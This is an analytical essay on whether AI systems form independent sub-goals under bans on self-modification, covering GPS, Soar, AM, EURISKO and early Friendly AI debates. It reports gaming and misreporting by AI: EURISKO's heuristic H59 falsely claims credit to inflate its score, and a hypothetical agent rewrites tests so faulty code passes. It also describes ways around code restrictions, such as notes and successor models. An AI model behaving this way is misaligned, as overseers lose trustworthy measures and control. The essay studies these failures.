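# Whether AI systems form their own sub-goals when they are barred from changing their own code

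## What counts as a sub-goal, and what counts as the system's code

A sub-goal is a state or task that a system pursues as a means to another goal. Programs have produced sub-goals since the late 1950s, when the first general-purpose planning program began to split a problem into smaller ones if it could not solve it directly. Self-modification is a different ability, that of a system to change its own program or another part of itself that governs its behaviour. Discussions of AI safety often cover the two together, because a system that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its aims, and a ban on self-modification looks like a simple way to preserve the aims its designers gave it.

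A ban on self-modification prevents new goals if a system must change its own code before it can pursue anything it was not told to pursue. If unchanged code can produce new goals as it runs, the ban does not prevent them, and any value it has must come from some other effect. A system that chooses for itself what to investigate also needs a standard for choosing, and it is not obvious that a system with locked code could ever have a standard other than its designers' own.

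### Three meanings of an "independent" sub-goal

A final goal is whatever designers build, train or tell a system to achieve for its own sake. Sub-goals, which many writers call instrumental goals, are subordinate to it. The clearest examples of systems that form sub-goals are planners, which choose among possible actions by predicting their results. *Classical Planning* (Russell, 2010) defines planning as devising a plan of action to achieve one's goals. A system can "expect" a result, in the sense used in the definition of a sub-goal, without having an inner life. A planner expects a new battery to make the car start if its model of the world contains that rule.

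People who worry that an AI system will form "independent" sub-goals may mean different things. Take a robot whose final goal is to deliver parcels. It finds the lift locked and goes to ask the caretaker for the key. Getting the key serves the robot's given goal, but if the designers neither listed nor foresaw it, it is an *unanticipated sub-goal*. If the robot goes on collecting lift keys in buildings where it has nothing to deliver, key collecting has become a *detached sub-goal*, a former means that the system keeps pursuing when it no longer serves the original goal. If the robot comes to rank buildings by how fast their caretakers answer the door, and plans its day accordingly, though nobody gave it that ranking, it has a *self-formed criterion*, a standard for ranking options that the system arrived at itself.

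Only the detached sub-goal conflicts with the final goal by definition. An unanticipated sub-goal may be harmless or disastrous, but the system pursues it to do what it was asked. A self-formed criterion may rank things well or badly. Evidence that fixed code yields unanticipated sub-goals therefore does not show whether it also yields detached sub-goals or self-formed criteria.

### Means-ends analysis in fixed code

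The evidence on unanticipated sub-goals begins with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon developed from an earlier program for proving theorems in logic and described in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (1959). GPS works on objects and operators. An operator is anything that turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. The program's main rule of thumb is means-ends analysis. GPS uses three types of goals: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object.

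To transform object *a* into object *b*, GPS compares them, picks out the most important difference and sets up the goal of reducing it. It then looks in a table for an operator that affects that kind of difference, sets up the goal of applying it, and checks whether *a* has the form the operator requires as input. If so, the operator runs and produces a new object, closer to *b*. If not, GPS sets up a sub-goal of transforming *a* into an object that meets this precondition, and applies the same procedure to the sub-goal.

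Newell and colleagues illustrated the idea with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school in a car that will not start. Norvig (1991), in *gps1.lisp*, turned the illustration into a working program, a simplified GPS in four short functions plus a list of six operators. Each operator has preconditions, a list of facts that it makes true and, where needed, a list of facts that it makes false. An operator is relevant to a goal if the goal is among the facts it makes true. Suppose that at the start the son is at home, the car needs a battery, and the parent has money and a phone book. The program then works backwards from the final goal:

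| Goal | Operator that achieves it | Preconditions not yet met |
|---|---|---|
| Son at school (final goal) | Drive son to school | Car works |
| Car works | Shop installs battery | Shop knows the problem; shop has money |
| Shop knows the problem | Tell shop the problem | In communication with shop |
| In communication with shop | Telephone shop | Phone number known |
| Phone number known | Look up number | None |
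| Shop has money | Give shop money | None |

That makes five sub-goals below the final goal. The program looks up the number, telephones, explains the fault, pays, has the battery installed and drives to school. Its four functions do not mention cars or telephones, and they do not change during the run. Only the list of facts that currently hold changes. The sub-goals come from recursion, because the function that achieves a goal calls the function that applies an operator, which calls the first function again on every precondition.

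GPS stored its program and goals separately in the same way. According to Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963), the core of the program took up about 4,700 words of storage. A separate working space of up to 16,000 words held the goals that the program created as it ran, each of which took up 100 to 150 words. These goals were data, and creating one did not change the core program.

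Dividing a problem into sub-goals can greatly reduce the search a planner has to do. If every step offers *b* choices and a solution takes *d* steps, a blind search has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possible sequences to try. Dividing the problem into *k* equal parts reduces that number to about *k* × *b*<sup>*d*/*k*</sup>. With ten choices per step and six steps, the undivided problem has a million sequences, while two halves of three steps have two thousand in total. Newell and colleagues made the same argument without the formula, but added that a division may not help, because the parts cannot always be carried out. Not every capable program relies on sub-goals, either. They noted in 1959 that no existing program for chess or checkers made essential use of the principle. Still, a designer who wants a system to solve long problems has a strong incentive to let it form sub-goals, and barring the system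 from changing its own code does not weaken that incentive.

Soar, a later architecture for building AI agents, made the creation of sub-goals automatic. Its first version dates from 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019), and Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom presented it in *Soar* (1986) as work towards a foundation for general intelligent behaviour. At each step a fixed procedure tries to select and apply one operator. If it can't, the agent has reached an impasse. According to the project's own description, this happens when no rule proposes an operator, when the rules propose several without sufficient grounds for choosing, or when the agent lacks the knowledge to apply the operator it has chosen. In each case the architecture creates a substate, a smaller problem whose purpose is to get past the impasse. When this happens depends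 on gaps in the agent's knowledge rather than on a decision by the programmer who built it.

### Why designers cannot list the sub-goals in advance

Norvig did list the possible sub-goals of the nursery-school problem, in the sense that he typed every one of them in as a precondition. His six operators contain nine different preconditions, and no sub-goal can fall outside those nine. But which of them the program actively pursues depends on the starting facts. If the car already works, the program pursues none.

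Even a program this small can form an odd sub-goal. Norvig's code treats "car needs battery" as a precondition like any other, so the program tries to make it true if it is false. Suppose the car will not start for some other reason, and the program has a seventh operator, "leave headlights on", which makes it true that the car needs a battery. The same four functions would then flatten the battery so that the shop could replace it. Each operator looks reasonable on its own, and the odd sub-goal appears only when the program combines them.

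GPS has an unlimited number of possible sub-goals, because the objects in its logic problems are expressions of any length and one operator lets the program attach any further expression to the one it has. Its designers had written the goal types, so they could state the form of every sub-goal, but they could not list the instances. The instances also depend on details of the program. To turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", the 1959 version went through sixteen goals, while GPS-2-2 needed ten. Of the six goals missing from the later version, three belonged to an operator that its preliminary test would have ruled out, and three were comparisons for which it no longer set up a separate goal.

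Larger problems cannot be worked out by hand. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1960), Minsky agreed that a computer can, in a sense, do only what people tell it to do, but noted that they can tell it to search for a solution they do not have. He estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> move choices in checkers and about 10<sup>120</sup> in chess, which is more than a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could work through. A designer who could say in advance which intermediate positions a good program would aim for would have little need for the program. *Designing an Artificial Student* (Hormann, 1964) added the environment as a source of uncertainty. The stored programs of its problem solver, Gaku, contained the information that determined its behaviour only implicitly, because what the system encountered outside partly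 controlled what it did.

GPS-2-2 printed a trace of its run with every goal numbered, so anyone could read afterwards what it had pursued and why, including sub-goals its designers had not anticipated. The designers also limited sub-goals without relying on a ban on self-modification. Before each attempt, the program checked limits on running time and on the depth of the goal tree. It also evaluated certain sub-goals before pursuing them. In the 1959 logic example, it dropped Goal 9 at this point because the difference to be reduced was no easier than the one it was already working on.

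These early planners offer no support for the stronger meanings of independence. A detached sub-goal needs somewhere to persist without its parent, and GPS had no such place. When it achieved a sub-goal, control went back to the goal above. Spector's *Planning* describes the same process as a stack, from which the planner removes each goal once it is satisfied. GPS also did not form its own criteria. It judged progress by a ranking of differences from most to least important, and its designers supplied the ranking. They thought it would be easy to have GPS work out which operators affect which differences, and they expected more specific standards of evaluation to require learning. EURISKO, a discovery program of the following decades, went much further in that direction.

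### What a ban on changing code would cover

The boundary of the code is less clear in Soar than in GPS, where the core is separate from the working space. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the architecture as a set of fixed computational building blocks. An agent's rules, however, are stored in its memory, and the agent adds to them. As *Flexibly Instructable Agents* explains, learning occurs whenever a sub-goal returns a result that resolves an impasse. Whether a rule learned this way counts as new code is a matter of definition, but the definition affects what a ban on changing code would do. A ban that covered only the architecture would change nothing, since no Soar agent rewrites it. A ban that covered the rules would prevent the agent from learning but not from forming sub-goals. The agent might even form more of them, because if it could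 not store the solution to an impasse, it would have to form the same sub-goal each time the situation recurred.

Most present-day systems are built around a neural network. Training sets the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A language model acts through a *scaffold*, an ordinary program that gives it prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. An *evaluator* is the test, score or reward used to judge the system's actions or changes. A system modifies itself when it changes its program, weights, scaffold or evaluator, and a *code restriction* is a rule or barrier that stops it from changing some or all of these. The phrase "changing its own code" describes changes to some of these parts better than others.

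| Part | What changing it means | Does a ban on "changing its own code" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Editing the software that runs the network | Yes, on any reading |
| Weights | Further training, or direct edits to the numbers | Not literally, since the weights are data; yes, if "code" means whatever determines behaviour |
| Scaffold | Editing the loop, the limits or the access to tools | Yes, if the scaffold counts as the system's "own" |
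| Prompts and stored memory | Writing notes or instructions that the model will read later | Usually not |
| Tools | Writing a new script, or connecting to a new service | Usually not, since the script is new code and not a change to the old |
| Evaluator | Altering the test, the score or the reward | Only if the ban names it, since it often sits outside the system |
| Successor system | Building or training another system | No; the original stays as it was |

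Most AI agents built on language models are *fixed-weight agents*: the model acts through a scaffold while its weights stay unchanged. Such an agent can comply with a strict ban on changing its weights or program and still write itself a note on Monday that changes what it does on Tuesday. If the ban also covered notes and all other memory, the agent could not carry a long task from one session to the next. Yet a stored instruction can steer a language model much as a line of code would, and an old argument against such bans is that data may act as code.

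The evaluator does not have to be part of the system, so a ban on changing the system's "own code" may not cover it. Suppose an agent has the task of making a piece of software pass its tests, and has permission to edit every file in the project, including the tests. If it rewrites a test so that the faulty software passes, it has changed the standard that decides whether it succeeded. But its program, weights and scaffold are the same as before, so it has not broken the ban. A successor system falls even further outside the ban's wording. An agent that trains a new model with different weights has not changed its own, and the new model can include any change that the ban kept out of the old one.

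## AM and EURISKO: two programs that chose their own research, 1976–1984

GPS could not start until someone gave it a problem, and its designers supplied the ranking of differences it used to judge progress. AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University in the mid-1970s, had no theorem to prove or final state to reach. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, describes how the program began with elementary set theory and looked for mathematics worth doing. Its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided it, stayed essentially the same throughout a run, but at any moment it had to choose among hundreds or thousands of possible next steps. Lenat built its successor, EURISKO, to fix AM's faults, and EURISKO could write new heuristics and even edit the code that controlled it. The pair therefore offers a rough comparison between a discovery program with fixed rules and one that could change its own.

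### How AM chose its next task

AM started with 115 concepts, including set, union and equality. Each was a data structure with about 25 slots, which Lenat called facets, for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations. Most facets were blank, and AM used about 250 heuristics to help fill them. Each heuristic had a condition and a list of actions, and each action could only propose a new task, create a new concept or change an entry in a facet.

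Each task in AM was an operation on one facet of one concept, such as filling in examples of sets. AM kept proposed tasks on a list called the agenda. Each task had one or more reasons, written as short English sentences. AM could check whether two reasons were identical but could not otherwise interpret them. The heuristic that proposed the task gave each reason a rating between 0 and 1000, calculated from the results so far. One heuristic proposed generalising any true-or-false test that random trials rarely passed, and rated this reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes. When AM tried "list equality" on 244 random pairs of lists, two pairs passed and 242 failed, giving the reason a rating of 3 × 242/2 = 363.

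Each concept had a worth on the same scale. Lenat set the worths of the original 115 concepts by hand, between 100 and 600. A concept's worth fell slowly over time and rose whenever AM found something interesting about it. The heuristic that created a concept also gave it a starting worth, usually calculated from the worths of the concepts the heuristic had used.

A single formula turned all this into a priority for each task:

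priority = min(1, √(*R*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *R*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …) / 1000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

The *R*s are the ratings of the task's reasons, and *A*, *F* and *C* are the worth of its act (such as "check" or "fill in"), facet and concept, respectively. Lenat set the values for acts and facets by hand. In the table below, the task about primes is his worked example, and the numbers for the competing task are invented for comparison.

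| | Check examples of primes | Check examples of perfect squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the reasons | 200, 300, 200, 500 | 600 |
| First factor | √420,000 / 1000 = 0.648 | 600 / 1000 = 0.600 |
| Worth of act, facet, concept | 100, 700, 800 | 100, 700, 700 |
| Second factor | 20 + 210 + 400 = 630 | 20 + 210 + 350 = 580 |
| Priority | 408 | 348 |

AM would take the primes first, although the squares have the highest-rated single reason. If a heuristic then finds a second reason for checking the squares and rates it at 500, the first factor rises to √610,000 / 1000 = 0.781, the priority rises to 453, and the squares go first. This reorders AM's work without changing its code. AM also used the priority to set how long to spend on a task, allowing roughly a tenth of the priority's value in seconds of computing time.

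Lenat wrote the formula as a first guess, with no theory behind it. He expected to have to change it but left it alone because it worked. He thought only its general features mattered: a new reason had to raise a task's priority, a repeated reason should hardly raise it, and if two tasks had the same reasons, the one about the worthier concept should come first.

### From sets to prime numbers

The thesis lists 256 tasks from what was perhaps AM's best run. The first was to find examples of composing two operations. It failed, so AM tried to find examples of set union. That failed too, so it looked for examples of sets and succeeded. These are sub-goals much like those of GPS or Soar, tasks that AM took up because an earlier one had failed. AM took up many later tasks because their reasons and worths scored well, not because an earlier task had failed.

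AM arrived at numbers after finding very few examples of equal structures at task 41. This led it to look for looser versions of equality, one of which was "same size". It then applied an operation called Canonize, which looks for a standard form such that two things that match under the loose test become identical under the strict one. For size, this form was a bag (a collection that allows repeats) filled with copies of one symbol. Three apples and three pears both become a bag of three identical symbols. The user renamed these bags "numbers". When AM restricted its bag operations to them, joining two bags became addition and taking one from another became subtraction. Multiplication followed at task 57.

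AM found the primes by applying a general rule that was not about numbers. The rule was that when an operation produces a few extreme results, AM should define the class of inputs that produce them. Starting from multiplication, AM had reached the operation that lists a number's divisors, and some of these lists were unusually short. At task 149 it therefore defined the classes of numbers with no divisors, with one, with two and with three. It found no examples of the first class and only the number 1 for the second, so it lowered the worth of both. It found many numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes, and raised the worth of that concept. It later conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, and that every even number is a sum of primes (in essence, Goldbach's conjecture). AM had no notion of proof, so it based these conjectures only on patterns it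 had found.

Lenat judged about 130 of AM's roughly 200 new concepts acceptable, including about two dozen he considered significant. He called the remaining 60 or 70 "real losers". For example, AM spent time on the set of even primes, which a mathematician would have recognized at once as trivial.

### Lenat's experiments on the ranking

While writing his thesis, Lenat began modifying AM, at first as a diversion. He changed its worth values, how it chose tasks from its agenda, the role of the reasons for those tasks, and its starting concepts.

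| What Lenat changed | What AM then did |
|---|---|
| Set all 115 starting worths to 200 | Made mostly the same discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long over each; the delay shrank as the run went on |
| Held those 115 worths at 200 for the whole run | Still recovered, because its later work dealt with newer concepts |
| Held every worth at 200, including those of new concepts | Fell further and further behind, with bursts of progress between leaps to unrelated topics |
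| Picked at random among the top 20 tasks | Needed about three times as much computing time per major discovery, and dropped topics halfway |
| Alternated the top task with a random one | Lost less than half its rate of discovery |
| Picked at random from the whole agenda, kept every task on it, and started all worths at 200 | Slowed down at least a hundredfold |
| Counted the reasons and ignored their ratings | Never ran whole classes of task, and followed accidents of the coding |
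| Removed the concept of equality | Never found numbers |
| Added about 20 concepts of plane geometry, with no new heuristics | Found congruent and similar triangles |

The worths Lenat typed in thus mattered little. They determined which task AM chose only when it had no specific reason to prefer one, and after he set them all equal, many drifted back to about their usual values. The ratings of the reasons mattered much more, as did AM's ability to record a lasting interest in a concept. These results deserve some caution, since Lenat ran only a few such experiments and judged the outcomes himself. He also considered the program too ad hoc for its numbers to mean much, and trusted the qualitative pattern more.

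### Whose ranking it was

Lenat wrote the priority formula and every small formula that rated a reason, and AM could not write new ones. He also adjusted the ranking when he disliked its effects. AM tended to switch between two topics whenever work on one of them slowed. Observers found this unpleasant, so he gave tasks on the current topic an extra reason, "focus of attention". AM also had the opposite fault, as when it kept composing the operation "compose" with itself, so he added a rule that discouraged regular behaviour.

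Nobody typed in the worth of primes, because AM did not have the concept when the run began. AM also sometimes ranked topics differently than Lenat would have. It spent a long time on numbers with unusually many divisors, which he "knew" to be far less valuable than primes. AM had respectable reasons to continue, since these numbers were the opposite extreme from primes, simple to define, and neither very common nor very rare. They turned out to have a regularity in their prime factors that was new to Lenat, though the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had found it in 1915.

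The levelled worths drifted back to their old values, which can support either side. This shows that the numbers Lenat typed in did not fix the ranking, but it also suggests that his heuristics did, since they led AM to much the same ranking from a different start. Lenat conceded that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" the discoveries. The geometry experiment counts against the most damaging version of this claim, that each rule was a disguised instruction to find one particular piece of number theory. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, had objected that calling a rule an "operation heuristic" does not make it apply to operations in general, but AM's rules for operations proved useful on lines and triangles, even though it had no rules specific to geometry.

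AM produced its own ranking by applying Lenat's standards to concepts he had not listed. It came closest to forming its own criterion as a by-product of the rule that created primes. That rule contained a template, from which AM derived the further rule that any conjecture linking primes with divisors or multiplication is interesting. AM filled in the particular case, but Lenat had written the general form, just as the designers of GPS had written the form of its sub-goals. A system with locked rules can therefore choose what to investigate, and surprise its designer by the choice, without having a standard of its own.

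### Letting the program write its own rules

AM's discoveries dwindled after a few levels. Lenat attributed this mainly to its failure to produce new heuristics. As its concepts got further from sets, fewer of its heuristics applied, and AM had to treat numbers with heuristics meant for objects in general. It could not easily make better ones, because the conditions of its heuristics were arbitrary pieces of code that it could not take apart. Lenat (1983) therefore extended his model of discovery in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*. He added two rarer steps to AM's cycle of gathering data, noticing patterns, forming hypotheses and making definitions: extracting new heuristics from experience, and changing how the program represents its knowledge.

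Lenat tried letting heuristics alter one another as AM had altered mathematical concepts, but *EURISKO*, also from 1983, reports that the results were terrible time after time. His explanation also suggests a different reason for AM's decline. Each AM concept was defined by a short program in Lisp, the language in which he had written AM itself, and AM made new concepts by altering and combining these programs. Short Lisp programs correspond closely to simple mathematical ideas, so a small change often produced another sensible idea. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets produced the definition of a list of lists. Heuristics were much longer, sometimes over a page, and the same kind of change nearly always wrecked them. AM's own definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page by the time its success rate fell.

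AM stalled only partly because its heuristics were fixed, and letting a program rewrite its heuristics was not enough to solve the problem. EURISKO began to find useful heuristics only as Lenat split each one into many small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. AM is also hard to classify as a locked program, because it constantly wrote new Lisp to define concepts while its heuristics and control code stayed the same. It would have run no differently under a ban on editing those two parts, but it could not have defined prime numbers if it had been barred from writing any new code.

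EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could examine, change or delete another. In one case, EURISKO followed a rule to generalise a heuristic called H12 because H12 had often succeeded. It replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It treated these rules as doubtful, recorded how they performed, and eventually kept two.

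The best-known results came from a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget and under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules. Under one of these rules, the best choice for almost any feature is a nearly extreme value. EURISKO's fleet accordingly had 96 ships where the game allowed 100, and most of them were small, slow and heavily armoured. It won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the game's rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet. The "nearly extreme" rule fits the definition of a self-formed criterion because EURISKO used it to rank designs, Lenat had not written it, and EURISKO was still using it the following year. AM had produced nothing comparable.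 If heuristics count as stored knowledge rather than code, as a Soar agent's learned rules may, a program could form such a criterion without breaking a ban on changing its code.

EURISKO's control code ran three nested loops, which chose a topic, then a task within it, then a heuristic to apply. Lenat represented these loops as concepts too, so that the program could improve them, but its changes to them "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to its poor grasp of programming and of learning. EURISKO's gains from modifying itself came mostly from new heuristics and new kinds of slot, with occasional small improvements to other parts of its code. None came from changes to the control loops, which a ban on self-modification would most obviously cover.

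### H59 and the protected layer

EURISKO also gave each heuristic a worth, which rose as the heuristic was credited with discoveries. H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but could not see what was so good about the rule when they read it. When they watched it run, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth. Its worth came from credit for conjectures to which it had contributed nothing.

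The fault was hard to repair because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code. Lenat could have added a check on false claims, but any ordinary safeguard would have been part of that code, and a later rule might have altered or removed it. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This restriction was meant to protect the evaluator, and the program was otherwise free to rewrite itself. Lenat reports no test of how well the restriction worked.

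In the terms of the previous section, claiming credit comes closest to an unanticipated sub-goal, because it was a means to high worth, which EURISKO measured, and nobody had foreseen it. It was not a self-formed criterion, because H59 supplied false information to the existing standard without changing it. Nor was it a detached sub-goal, since it still served the score. Even "sub-goal" is slightly too strong. A planner predicts that its action will bring about a result, whereas H59 contained no prediction that a name on a list would raise its worth. EURISKO generated many rules and kept those that scored well, so a rule that raised its own score was bound to do well if it ever appeared.

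H59 could arise because EURISKO could write new rules and those rules could alter its list of discoverers. Writing new rules is self-modification in the usual sense, but adding a name to the list only changes a record. A system with entirely fixed code could do that too if its permitted actions included editing the record. A ban on new rules would have prevented H59 from arising in EURISKO, but it would not have protected the list from an existing rule.

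EURISKO won its tournaments through the same kind of search that found a loophole in its own scoring and corrupted the measure by which it learned. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat described such finds as loopholes that revealed little about real warfare, but he was content with them because his aim was to win.

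During what Lenat called a daring but ill-advised experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. No person had written this standard for judging rules, so, unlike H59, it was a clear if short-lived example of a criterion the program formed itself. If EURISKO had applied it throughout, it would have lost everything it had learned about how to search. But the heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck EURISKO picked it as one of the first to delete. The protected layer would not have prevented the loss, because it guarded the scoring and not the rules.

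### Lenat's own part, and the dispute over the programs

Neither program worked alone. During the fleet-design runs, which took about 1,300 hours of computing time, Lenat went through EURISKO's output every 12 hours or so. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He had also entered 146 concepts for the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and EURISKO about 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. This weakens the case that the "nearly extreme" rule was EURISKO's own criterion, because the program formulated it among rules that Lenat had already sorted by his own judgement.

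AM is harder to assess. Lenat writes that the discoveries in the thesis come from totally unguided runs. But the list of tasks shows the user giving AM better methods for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors, and the divisor method came just before the step to primes. These methods made AM faster and did not tell it what to look for. However, AM had been finding divisors slowly and gave each task only a limited time, so the added speed may have affected what it found.

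Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, a journal article that shares its short title with the thesis, used the program as a case study of a wider fault in AI research. They argued that researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always making the theoretical content clear, which left others no stable base to build on. AM's performance was impressive, but its techniques remained somewhat obscure. Parts of the thesis support this criticism. It presents the heuristics in condensed English, and Lenat admits that many of them were merged into large pieces of code in the program, so he could not trace what each one contributed. Even the priority formula does not fit his first example of an agenda entry, which has reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 and a priority of 300. With those ratings, the formula cannot give more than 245.

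Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same journal with *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). Lenat strongly agreed with the critics' moral about how AI research is reported, and wished only that they had picked someone else's program to dissect. If the published account leaves AM's techniques obscure, readers of the thesis cannot tell how much of AM's progress from sets to numbers Lenat had built in. That uncertainty affects how far AM's choices were its own, but not the narrower finding that a program with fixed heuristics kept reordering its work in response to what it found.

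For decades outsiders could not settle such questions because they did not have the programs. In 2023, people reported that source code for both had survived in a public archive of the Stanford laboratory's old files. The archive also holds *Evaluating AM* (1978), the thesis's chapter of self-assessment. With the code, researchers can compare the English heuristics with what AM ran, and see whether the rule that led to primes was as general as Lenat's wording suggests. They can also look for EURISKO's protected layer and check which parts of the program it covered. But they cannot learn from the code which rules Lenat deleted on a given morning, or what EURISKO would have done with those rules if he had kept them.

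## The argument that a ban on self-modification would be worked around, 2001–2008

EURISKO could rewrite its own control loops, but its changes always produced bugs. By 2000 a few writers were thinking about machines that would do this well, and they disagreed about whether such a machine should be free to replace the goals its designers had given it. Some of the argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. One participant was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky (2004) later admitted that he had once wrongly believed superintelligent machines were bound to be benevolent. By September 2000 he was asking how a machine built to be friendly might stop being so.

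Yudkowsky (2000), in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, imagined a system that treats everything it does, from playing chess to improving itself, as a sub-goal of one final goal, friendliness. The best way to play chess hardly depends on whether the final goal is friendly or hostile, so as the system learns, it gains a great deal of skill at its sub-goals while the final goal stays as undeveloped as it was at the start. This raises the question of whether later versions of the system might give the sub-goals priority. Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI*, answered that they would, and that this was "a feature, not a bug". He wanted the machine to work out goals for itself. If it concluded that the meaning of life was X, then X had to be able to overwrite the final goal its programmers had set.

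Three weeks earlier, Hal Finney, another member of the list, had argued that the idea of a system choosing its own goals was close to a contradiction. Yudkowsky (2000) quotes his reasoning in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, which was that choosing requires a ranking and a ranking implies existing goals. Finney gave EURISKO as an example of a program that could not choose its goals, and Yudkowsky agreed. The next day, in the same thread, Yudkowsky (2000) added that people can specify the final goals of a machine above a certain level of intelligence, but not its sub-goals.

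Finney's argument is convincing about the first standard a system uses, but it does not rule out the system forming later ones itself. EURISKO already had winning as a standard, and that led it to its "nearly extreme" rule for ship designs. Fabulich's machine would also begin with a given standard, because he described its true goal as "the truth". On this view, a system can form its own standards as long as an earlier one leads it to them.

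### Sub-goals as beliefs about what leads to what

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated the outcome Fabulich had welcomed as a failure. He used the term "subgoal stomp" for cases in which a sub-goal defeats the final goal it should serve. In his example, an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. This kills everyone, including the person who asked.

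Yudkowsky saw two main ways for this to happen. The AI might not look far enough ahead to notice the damage, or its programmers might have made the proof its final goal when they wanted it only as a means to something else. LessWrong Wiki's *Subgoal Stomp* also uses the term for two kinds of failure, and illustrates them with people. In the first example, a person seeks money for the sake of a better life and ends up caring only about money. In the second, a manager pays a bonus for every software bug found and fixed, and her engineers work together to produce bugs that are easy to fix. Only the first example involves a detached sub-goal, because the engineers are doing exactly what the manager chose to reward.

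Yudkowsky's remedy was what he called a cleanly causal goal system. It contains only final goals, decisions and beliefs. A sub-goal has no separate existence in it, and is simply a belief that one event leads to another. Its value is the extent to which it leads to the final goal. One simple way to put this in numbers, for a sub-goal *B* and a final goal *A*, is:

value of *B* = value of *A* × (chance of *A* with *B* − chance of *A* without *B*)

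The parcel robot from the first section has a 90 per cent chance of delivering the parcel to the fifth floor if it has the lift key, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, because someone may unlock the lift. If a delivery is worth 100, the key is worth 100 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 70. Then the recipient comes downstairs and takes the parcel. The delivery is now complete with or without the key, so the key is worth 100 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the robot has no reason to keep looking for it, even though no one deleted a goal. If the robot had stored the figure of 70 separately, as AM stored the worth of each concept, it might have kept collecting keys until some other rule lowered the number.

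The remedy depends on the system's beliefs being right. If Norvig's nursery-school program could leave the headlights on, it would flatten a good battery so that the shop could replace it. A causal goal system need not do this. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions in which *C* usually leads to *B* and *B* usually leads to *A*, but *C* never leads to *A*. A car that needs a battery (*B*) can usually be made to work (*A*), but flattening the battery (*C*) does not help a car with some other fault, and a system that knew this would give *C* no value. If it instead believed, as Norvig's program in effect did, that a new battery makes any car work, it would flatten the battery too.

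Working out every value afresh from the final goal also takes time, so a fast system will learn shortcuts, and it can keep using a shortcut after the reason for it has gone. Yudkowsky gave the example of a programmer who asks an AI the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. The AI learns to answer "six" for the hour, and when the programmer asks at 7:13, it replies that the time is 6:13. He proposed that the system record which sub-goal each shortcut came from, so that it could drop the shortcut when that sub-goal no longer applied. That would not catch the clock error, because telling the time is still a valid sub-goal. For such cases he relied on the system to predict its own bad habits, and expected harmless errors to appear in the laboratory well before dangerous ones.

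He also considered a system whose final goal can be achieved once and never undone. Afterwards, every action has a value of zero. The system might then stop, but if it had failed to cancel all its old sub-goals, it might lock on to one and pursue that instead. It would then have a detached sub-goal, despite being designed not to have any.

Whether or not a program rewrites its own code, it can have detached sub-goals if it stores their values separately and fails to update them, and it can avoid them if it keeps deriving their values from the final goal. Yudkowsky described a design rather than a working program, so he had no results to show how well it would work.

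People also asked Yudkowsky whether an AI with curiosity as a sub-goal might find curiosity more interesting than friendliness and make it the top goal. He replied that this assumed a measure of interest separate from the goal system, and that nobody had explained where the measure would come from. Lenat gave AM such a measure through heuristics that rated what was interesting. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works for a machine without one, but designers of discovery programs often have good reason to include one.

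### Omohundro's argument about locked code

*Creating Friendly AI* already argued against controlling an AI by inhibitions that its programmers impose from outside. If programmers insert code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green, it will believe this for a while, but a mature AI will examine its beliefs, spot the anomaly and correct it. Yudkowsky thought a mature AI would treat inhibitions against unfriendly acts the same way. But he was writing about what he called a seed AI, which has full access to its own source code, so his argument does not cover an AI that could find the offending code but could not change it.

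Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, took up that case in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He had presented the same argument at a conference in March 2008, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the transcript. He starts by defining an intelligent system broadly, as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal can be anything, and the system can use neural networks, logical rules or something else. His running example is a robot that plays chess.

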